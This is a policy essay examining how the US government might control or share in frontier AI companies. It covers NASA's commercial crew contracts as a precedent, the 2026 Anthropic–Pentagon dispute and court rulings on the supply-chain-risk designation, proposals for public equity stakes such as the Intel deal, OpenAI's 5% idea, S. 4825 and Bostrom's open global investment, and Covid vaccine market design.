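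In September 2014 NASA extended the approach to astronauts. It agreed to pay Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to develop and certify a capsule and then fly up to six missions each. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020. Boeing's Starliner failed to reach the space station on an uncrewed test in December 2019 and did not carry people until June 2024. Helium leaks and faulty thrusters on that flight led NASA to bring the capsule back empty. Its two astronauts, who had expected to stay about eight days, stayed nine months and came home in a SpaceX capsule. By early 2025 Boeing had recorded losses of more than $2 billion on Starliner, most of which taxpayers would have paid under a cost-reimbursement contract.

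A fixed price protects the government only if it can let the company fail. In 2016 NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287 million on top of its fixed prices, partly to keep it as a second supplier of astronaut flights to the International Space Station. NASA's inspector general later criticised the payment. Boeing's troubles nonetheless left SpaceX as the only American company able to fly astronauts there. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he would retire the capsule used for those flights. He took it back within hours, but NASA would have had no American replacement.

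AI suits the customer model better than spaceflight does in some ways. The leading developers have many other customers and do not need public money to build their models. Officials can also try a finished model before they buy it, which avoids having to define AGI in a contract. But NASA was one of SpaceX's most important early customers, so it could shape the vehicles through what it paid for, whereas the government is only a minor customer for Anthropic. NASA also never had to argue with SpaceX about what astronauts did after they arrived. An AI company can attach conditions to how customers use its product, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such conditions.

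### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Pentagon users worked under a looser policy than ordinary customers. By January 2026 that policy let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what the military did with Claude.

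In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

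Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, since they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

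Two days later Amodei refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. O'Brien (2026) reported that Amodei could not "in good conscience" accept the demand but was not walking away from the talks.

In a social media post on the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off access within days.

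The formal letters, dated 3 March, were narrower than Hegseth's post. They applied to defence procurement and did not stop contractors from using Claude in their other work, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Mayer Brown also noted that no American company had ever received such a designation. On 4 March, with the designation already signed, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, but they never signed one.

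Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The Pentagon's contracts were worth a tiny fraction of that. The risk to revenue came from the many companies that sell to the military and also buy from Anthropic. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and with human responsibility for the use of force, according to The Intercept (2026). OpenAI (2026) also ruled out high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same deal to every AI company.

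The contract nevertheless lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", within its operational requirements and established safety procedures. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the company also relies on how it supplies the models, which run only in the cloud, so the military does not get a copy to install on a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that sort requests or answers and can flag forbidden ones. It says this lets it check that nobody crosses its limits.

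Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim about domestic surveillance misleading at best. If the contract forbids only what the law forbids, it does not address Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI. OpenAI's technical checks could still catch some abuses, but outsiders cannot test them.

In one respect OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic had. Anthropic handed over a model that it could not afterwards watch, change or switch off, while OpenAI runs software alongside its model and can update it. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier would interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement gives a supplier more opportunity to do so, though the agreement may contain unpublished safeguards against this. In public, officials attacked Anthropic's refusal to accept their wording.

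### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth and Trump based their case on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, makes the argument more carefully. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. Congress and the courts already decide what is lawful, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions puts its judgment above theirs. Another supplier could also impose limits that people who like Anthropic's might oppose, such as refusing to let its models help defend a particular ally.

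The government also made the practical argument that commanders cannot plan around a tool that might refuse to work. The Pentagon pointed to an episode in 2025 in which Claude turned down some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also objected that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would not want to wait for that call during an attack, and the arrangement would also have given the company what Hart calls residual control rights.

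The first two episodes are weak evidence. In the first, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the second, the record does not show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. The phone call is harder for the company to defend. A contract could deal with it by letting commanders act first and settle the argument with the company afterwards, but neither side is known to have proposed that.

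Anthropic did not claim a right to approve operations. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. It argued more like an aircraft maker telling an air force how fast a plane can safely fly. That comparison fits autonomous weapons well, because the company had tested Claude and believed it would make mistakes that killed people. It fits surveillance less well. Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but its main objection was that the law permits too much. Elected officials have a much stronger claim to decide that question, since changing the law is Congress's job.

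But Anthropic was refusing to supply the tool, which did not stop Congress or the Pentagon from doing anything. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The government's argument would be much stronger if only one company could do the work, or if every capable company refused, because then private firms would be deciding what the armed forces could do.

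### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had based its designation on two different laws, which send legal challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Products covered | Those for national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
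| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Final ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Status in late November 2026 | Blocked | In force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin's rulings also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The Pentagon had worked with the company under the same limits for two years and had granted it top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The official justification was a four-page memo in which Michael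 wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that a company could hardly sabotage a model it could not access after delivery. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

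The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that is true of every frontier model, including the ones the Pentagon has kept.

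In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that the limits Anthropic admits it trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

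The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already running on military systems. The court relied instead on the company's role in training Claude and its ability to supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court also treated the Pentagon's failure to give the required advance notice as harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that this law, like the one in the California case, requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

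Both rulings can stand because the laws are worded differently, but the judges disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term. The government weakened its case by telling Lin that the risk would remain whatever the contract said, since Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it. But the timing supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government took no such action until the company refused the term.

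On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The judges had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would agree to rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases.

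The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two in the court record, and he may have been describing ones the company had offered to drop. He also said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities".

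### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI policy researchers, predicted that the US government would gradually take control of AI companies without buying or seizing them. They called this "soft nationalization". (Thierer uses the phrase for equity stakes and profit-sharing, which involve at least some ownership.) In Cheng and Katzke's account, the government accumulates policy levers such as contract terms, security requirements, oversight of company decisions and limits on who may use a model. Each may be modest, but with enough of them the government could direct a company much as an owner would, while the shareholders still owned it and bore the losses.

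In 2026 the government used contract wording, a presidential order and a procurement law against Anthropic, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. In June it also restricted exports of two of the company's models. The D.C. Circuit's ruling upholding Anthropic's designation under the supply-chain law adds to the government's power. Congress wrote that law with hostile or compromised suppliers in mind, but agencies may now be able to use it against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with what they want, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

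Hegseth's January order may matter more than anything he did to Anthropic, because it requires the same wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The eight companies that signed classified-network agreements in May accepted similar terms. Outsiders cannot tell how many did so because of what happened to Anthropic, since some had never objected. But any company that now considers refusing knows it might be treated as Anthropic was.

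The government has not gained control of Anthropic, however. The company still has both limits, and in November its shares started trading at a value of almost $2 trillion. Lin blocked the measure that threatened it most, the ban on commercial dealings with defence contractors. The Pentagon gave up its influence as a customer when it expelled Anthropic. Other officials were trying to work with the company. In April senior White House officials discussed its Mythos model with Amodei, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Soft nationalization would require the government to use its levers together, but in this dispute different parts of the government used them against each other.

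The dispute gives the customer model mixed support. Anthropic offered to leave quietly, and the Pentagon could have ended the agreement and bought from other suppliers, including OpenAI. Anthropic would have lost a small part of its revenue. Several free-market groups and advocates of lighter regulation, including the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress and Dean Ball, backed Anthropic in a court brief. But unlike a private customer, which can only go elsewhere if it dislikes a seller's terms, a government can also tell thousands of other companies what to do. The model therefore works only if courts or Congress limit what the government may do to a supplier that refuses.

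The model also depends on the government being able to replace its suppliers, and the Pentagon found replacing one harder than Hegseth had suggested. He allowed up to six months to remove Claude, and the military used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. NASA had paid two companies to build crew capsules so that it would not depend on one, but it came to depend on SpaceX anyway.

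## The case for a public ownership stake in AI companies

Some people want the public to own part of the AI companies because a shareholder, unlike a customer, can be in dispute with a company and still share in its profits. Private investors would keep the rest, which distinguishes the idea from nationalisation.

OpenAI has suggested that the leading developers each give about 5% of their shares to a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to take half of every large AI company, with votes and board seats. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments worldwide buy shares in private developers. An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and a vote on how it is run, but companies can issue shares that give one without the other.

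### What the government got from Intel

The main American precedent is the chipmaker Intel. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, the Biden administration awarded Intel about $11 billion, but the company had received only $2.2 billion when the Trump administration held up the rest. On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China, and the two met at the White House four days later. On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer phoned Intel's finance chief and offered to release the grants in return for about a tenth of the company.

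Intel's records of the call came out in a shareholder's lawsuit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel* (2026), the lawyer warned Intel against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the directors could refuse, but that he could not predict the consequences. The directors signed on 22 August.

Intel agreed to issue the US government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. That is about $20.47 a share, and the shares had a market value of $10.7 billion. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, the government paid $5.7 billion at closing and received about 275 million shares. Intel set aside the other 159 million and releases them as the government pays up to $3.2 billion for a separate programme of chipmaking for official use. If Intel stops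 qualifying for those payments, the government gets half of the remaining shares at no charge, and Intel cancels the other half.

The government's stake in Intel gives it no board seat and no special right to information, according to Ars Technica's *Intel details everything that could go wrong*. It must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, except on matters such as those that could endanger the funding agreement. It also has a warrant to buy up to 241 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chipmaking business falls below 51%. The warrant penalizes Intel for selling its factories, because the government could then buy cheap shares at the other owners' expense.

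Intel's share price peaked at $142.35 on 30 June 2026, when the 433.3 million shares were worth $61.7 billion. By 1 December the price had fallen to $62.54 and the value to $27.1 billion, still about three times what the government had agreed to pay. Both values include the shares that Intel has set aside. The government had received roughly 300 million shares by late September, worth about $19 billion at the December price.

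The deal was worth less to taxpayers than these gains. Congress had provided the money for factories, and the original grants tied payment to milestones such as finishing construction. The Commerce Department dropped those milestones for the money it paid at closing. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes the exchange as equity in place of a guarantee of new factories. Any factory that Intel now builds late, or never builds, counts against the gains.

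Intel is also only one case. In 2008 and 2009 the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company, and it lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares, according to Fortune (2025). It bought that stake to stop a collapse and sold it within about five years. Officials have announced no plan to sell the Intel stake. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the government's deals, says officials put very little effort into how to get out of them. Selling a large block of Intel shares could lower the price before the sale was complete, because it would signal that the government had lost faith in the company.

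### Influence without votes

Intel consults the government, its largest shareholder, even though their agreement appears to give the government money without control. Before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Nothing published about the deal required the call, but Tan had reason to make it because the president had tried to get him dismissed a year earlier.

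The influence also works in Intel's favour. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the podcast's hosts, cites a *New York Times* report that Lutnick asked Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and others to consider Intel when they next needed chips. The Commerce Department's lawyer had hinted in his offer at what a friendly administration could do for Intel, including with customers, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*. Some of the rise in Intel's shares may therefore reflect government help, though nobody has shown how much. If Lutnick steered orders to Intel, the taxpayers' gain came partly from rival chipmakers.

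The government has also obtained control without much money. As a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, it took a "golden share", which has almost no value as an investment but lets the government block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad or cutting planned investment.

### Dozens of deals on uncertain legal ground

Mint reported that by late October 2026 the second Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, worth around $30 billion. At least 16 were with companies in metals, minerals and other natural resources, 14 were in semiconductors and nine were in quantum computing. Buying stakes in frontier AI developers would be a departure, because the government has mostly invested in companies that were struggling or in fields where private money was scarce.

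Other governments buy into AI companies more directly. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026. Chinese state funds have invested in AI for more than a decade, often in return for a say in the companies' decisions.

Almost no American statute expressly lets an agency take shares in a company in exchange for a grant or a permit. According to Lawfare, officials instead rely on broad wording in laws written for other purposes. The CHIPS Act neither authorises nor forbids taking equity. In 2022 Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment that would have required companies receiving grants to hand over shares or warrants, but the Senate never adopted it. The Pentagon appears to have taken its stake in MP Materials, a rare-earths company,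 under a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the president act "without regard to the limitations of existing law". The International Development Finance Corporation has the clearest authority, because Congress allowed it in 2018 to buy minority stakes.

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 prevents an agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless Congress has specifically authorised it. The government could answer that owning a minority stake does not turn Intel into an agency. Opponents could also argue that the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before the executive does something of great economic importance.

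Courts have had little chance to settle these questions because a company that agrees to a deal will not normally sue over it. Lawfare suggested that a shareholder might sue, and in March 2026 Intel investor Richard Paisner did. He argues that the directors gave away a valuable stake to obtain money Intel had already won, and that the Commerce Department had no authority to demand it. Intel says its directors negotiated better terms and got the money sooner. In May, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would retroactively give the existing deals a legal framework.

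### Small voluntary stakes

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy document proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings. By July it had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other developers do the same. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion OpenAI later sought in a new funding round.

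Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5% stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion, or roughly $2,300 for each American, paid once. If the government sold a tenth of the shares every year and the price rose by 10% a year, the sales would raise $1.4 trillion over ten years. Hill and Menke consider this far too little, since Social Security alone will need another $2.6 trillion by 2032. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which spends its returns and keeps its capital.

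Trump likes the idea of voluntary stakes. When *TIME* asked him in the autumn whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Reuters had reported in July that Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake. In October Anthropic instead pledged 5% of its shares to a fund inside the company, subject to stockholder approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. At Anthropic's November valuation of almost $2 trillion, the pledged shares would be worth nearly $100 billion. The company had not yet said who would govern the fund or who would benefit.

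If the government were given shares in AI companies, it would need a body to hold them. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but an executive order cannot create one. According to *AI*, a paper from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, Congress would have to set up the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide when to sell them and how to spend the proceeds.

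Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired Sanders's bill, distrust the voluntary route. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they expect it to produce shares without votes, or private promises of revenue that this president or the next could cancel. They call it a form of corruption in which companies buy relief from regulation. Hillman has described a stake in OpenAI more mildly, as closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants to show investors that the government supports OpenAI before the company sells shares to the public. None of this proves a bad motive, but a company that expects new laws has an obvious reason to make the government a part-owner on lenient terms.

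### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time tax on companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would pay in newly issued shares, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. An investor's 10% stake would become 5%. The government would receive half of every class of share, including any that give founders extra votes.

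Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from names supplied by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. According to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, those representatives would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when that hurt the company's finances, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block an ordinary shareholder resolution but could not pass one without another shareholder's support.

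The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would cover a payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in the country. Many AI companies spend more on computing than they earn, so they have little to pay in dividends. If the fund raised the money by selling 5% of its shares each year, its holding would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and it would lose votes in proportion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund could sell shares regularly without losing its influence, but this would be true only if the sales were small. If the commissioners used their votes to demand dividends instead, the money would come out of the companies' spending on research and data centres.

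The $7 trillion estimate also relies on current share prices, which investors set expecting directors to try to make money for them. And the government would take half of any shares a company issued later. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it the fund's, and it raises $10 billion from new investors. It is then worth $110 billion, and the fund owns $55 billion. The new investors want $10 billion in shares for their money, which leaves the old private owners with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. Each dollar raised would cost them 50 cents, so companies would borrow more or build less.

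Sanders argues that if share prices fall, the companies will bear the loss and the government will not. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to count on an annual payment would see it shrink, perhaps in the same recession that cost them their jobs.

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law's constitutionality. They could argue that transferring half a company is an uncompensated seizure of property, not a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. The case supports paying a tax in something other than cash, but it is a weaker precedent for taking control, because the shells gave the state no voting rights in a company.

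Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control in the November midterms, according to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*, but the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Its supporters would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes that one or more private developers sell shares to anyone, including foreign governments and citizens of rival countries, without any government owning a company outright. Each country might be limited to 20% of the shares. The host government would still regulate safety, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. The company might also place data centres in several countries, so that no single government could easily seize everything. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement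 comes fairly close to this, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought it closer.

He expects wide ownership to protect the companies, because influential people everywhere would lose money if a government confiscated them. It might also calm rival states a little, since they would share in the profits of a project they did not control. He doubts this would be enough to make China give up its own projects.

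His fairness argument uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AI and every American had an equal share, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

Whether a public stake would spread ownership more equally depends on who counts as the public. Across the world's population, equal shares for US citizens alone would be slightly less equal than current share ownership, which Bostrom estimates has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. Among Americans, equal shares for every citizen would be far more equal than the stock market, where the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares.

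Bostrom would allow several classes of share with, for illustration, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900 million shares of the first class, 90 million of the second and 10 million of the third, the owners of the third class would be entitled to 1% of the profits but have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders would probably hold many of the high-vote shares. Owning shares would not guarantee access to the product either, because the American government could still restrict exports, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

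| Arrangement | Share of the company | Votes | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | Must generally follow the board | None |
| OpenAI's idea | About 5% | Not announced | Not announced |
| S. 4825 | 50% | Half of the total | Yes |
| Open global investment | Spread among investors worldwide | Vary by class of share | Through ordinary shareholder elections |

### Shares compared with taxes

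The simplest argument for public stakes is that taxpayers who share the risk should share the reward. This argument is stronger for a struggling company that needs public money than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have raised most of their money privately.

Another argument, made by Sanders, is that AI companies built their models from the knowledge and creative work of humanity, so the public should own part of the result. But the people who produced that work live all over the world, and a fund that paid only Americans would leave most of them out. On this point Bostrom's proposal is closer to Sanders's principle than Sanders's own bill is, although it makes people pay for their shares.

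The strongest argument is about wages. If AI replaces a lot of human work, more of the economy's income will go to the owners of the machines, and the poorer half of Americans own only about 2.5% of the country's wealth. Shares would give them some income that rises as their wages fall. Mallaby doubts that a small stake would be enough. He calculates that 5% of the twelve largest companies using AI would give each American under 18 a one-time sum of just under $20,000.

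A tax on profits could achieve much of what a public stake would. The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits. From every $100 of profit, a company has $79 left, and a 5% shareholder has a claim on $3.95 of that. Raising the tax rate from 21% to 25% would therefore be worth about as much to the government as a 5% stake in a profitable company, without the government owning shares. A stake has an advantage when a company is not yet profitable, because the company pays little tax while investors may already value it at hundreds of billions of dollars. If the government waits to tax the profits, companies could also lobby it out of doing so.

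### Owning what the government regulates

A government that owns shares in an AI company also regulates it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* notes that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same objection in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. He doubts that the government could stay neutral as an owner, because it buys from these companies, taxes them and can prosecute them.

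Suppose a new testing requirement would lower a company's value by $20 billion. A 5% stake would lose $1 billion, a small sum in the federal budget, while the 50% stake would lose $10 billion. Officials might accept even that for the sake of safety, but voters who received an annual payment from the fund would notice if it shrank. The payments would therefore give the public a reason not to slow AI down, even though Sanders wants the public to have that power.

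Voting rights could offset part of this. A fund that could elect directors and block resolutions would have some means of pressing a company to delay an unsafe model, while a fund with non-voting shares would have the same financial interest in releasing it and no formal power to object. This is a point in favour of Sanders's version over OpenAI's. The benefit depends on the commissioners, though, whom presidents of either party would nominate. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned against government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them.

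The American Action Forum also objects that the fund could weaken competition. US competition law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two rival companies, because the rivals might stop competing. Under S. 4825, the same fund would have representatives on the board of every large AI company, all with the same instructions. The bill would forbid the fund from coordinating how the companies compete, but coordination would be hard to detect among representatives with identical goals. Customers could face higher prices and slower improvement. Common ownership could appeal to people who fear a race between developers, for the same reason that a single government project could.

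## Who should bear the risk, and whether AI needs public money

A public stake would share out the gains from AI, but someone must also bear the losses. In 2020 the US government agreed to bear many of the vaccine makers' losses. Drug companies normally wait for approval before building large factories, and at least six months then pass before mass vaccination. The government shortened that wait by paying for factories early.

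### What speed was worth in 2020

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated what that time was worth in dollars. They took the International Monetary Fund's estimate that the pandemic was costing the world economy $500 billion a month and doubled it to account for deaths, illness and lost schooling. They then calculated how much of this harm the world would avoid with vaccine factories of different sizes.

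| Courses the world can make per year | Benefit over two years | Time to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | 66 months |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | 34 months |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | 23 months |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | 18 months |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | 14 months |

By early 2021, companies had installed capacity for roughly 3 billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine, with an average benefit of about $5,800 per course. That average includes the earliest courses, which do the most good, so it is a poor guide to whether governments should have paid for more. For the next billion courses, Castillo and colleagues estimate a benefit of $576 per course if the factories opened in July 2021 and $989 if they opened in April. Vaccine makers were selling courses for $6 to $40. Counting only the harm to economic output, the July figure would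 be $288, seven times the highest price.

A company invests according to the price it will get, so it had little reason to build that extra factory. A promise to buy doses only partly solves this, because a company that earns the same whether it delivers in six months or eighteen saves money by building a small factory and running it for longer. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommend paying for the factory itself. *Preparing for a Pandemic*, by Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, finds that buyers in a hurry should also carry most of the risk of failure.

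Some of these economists had pressed governments to spend more, so they were partly judging their own advice. One of them, Alex Tabarrok, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that governments had spent perhaps $20 billion on vaccines. He added that if their advance purchases had raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses, the purchases were worth $2.4 trillion. Nobody knows how much capacity the companies would have built without government help, but the purchases would have paid for themselves if they had achieved a hundredth of that benefit.

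### Private money and the cost of a model

AI developers have no trouble raising money for unproven products. Large US technology companies had already spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That is more than four times the usual $18 billion estimate of Operation Warp Speed's cost. If a government shared the cost of Anthropic's next model, it would mostly be replacing money that investors were willing to provide.

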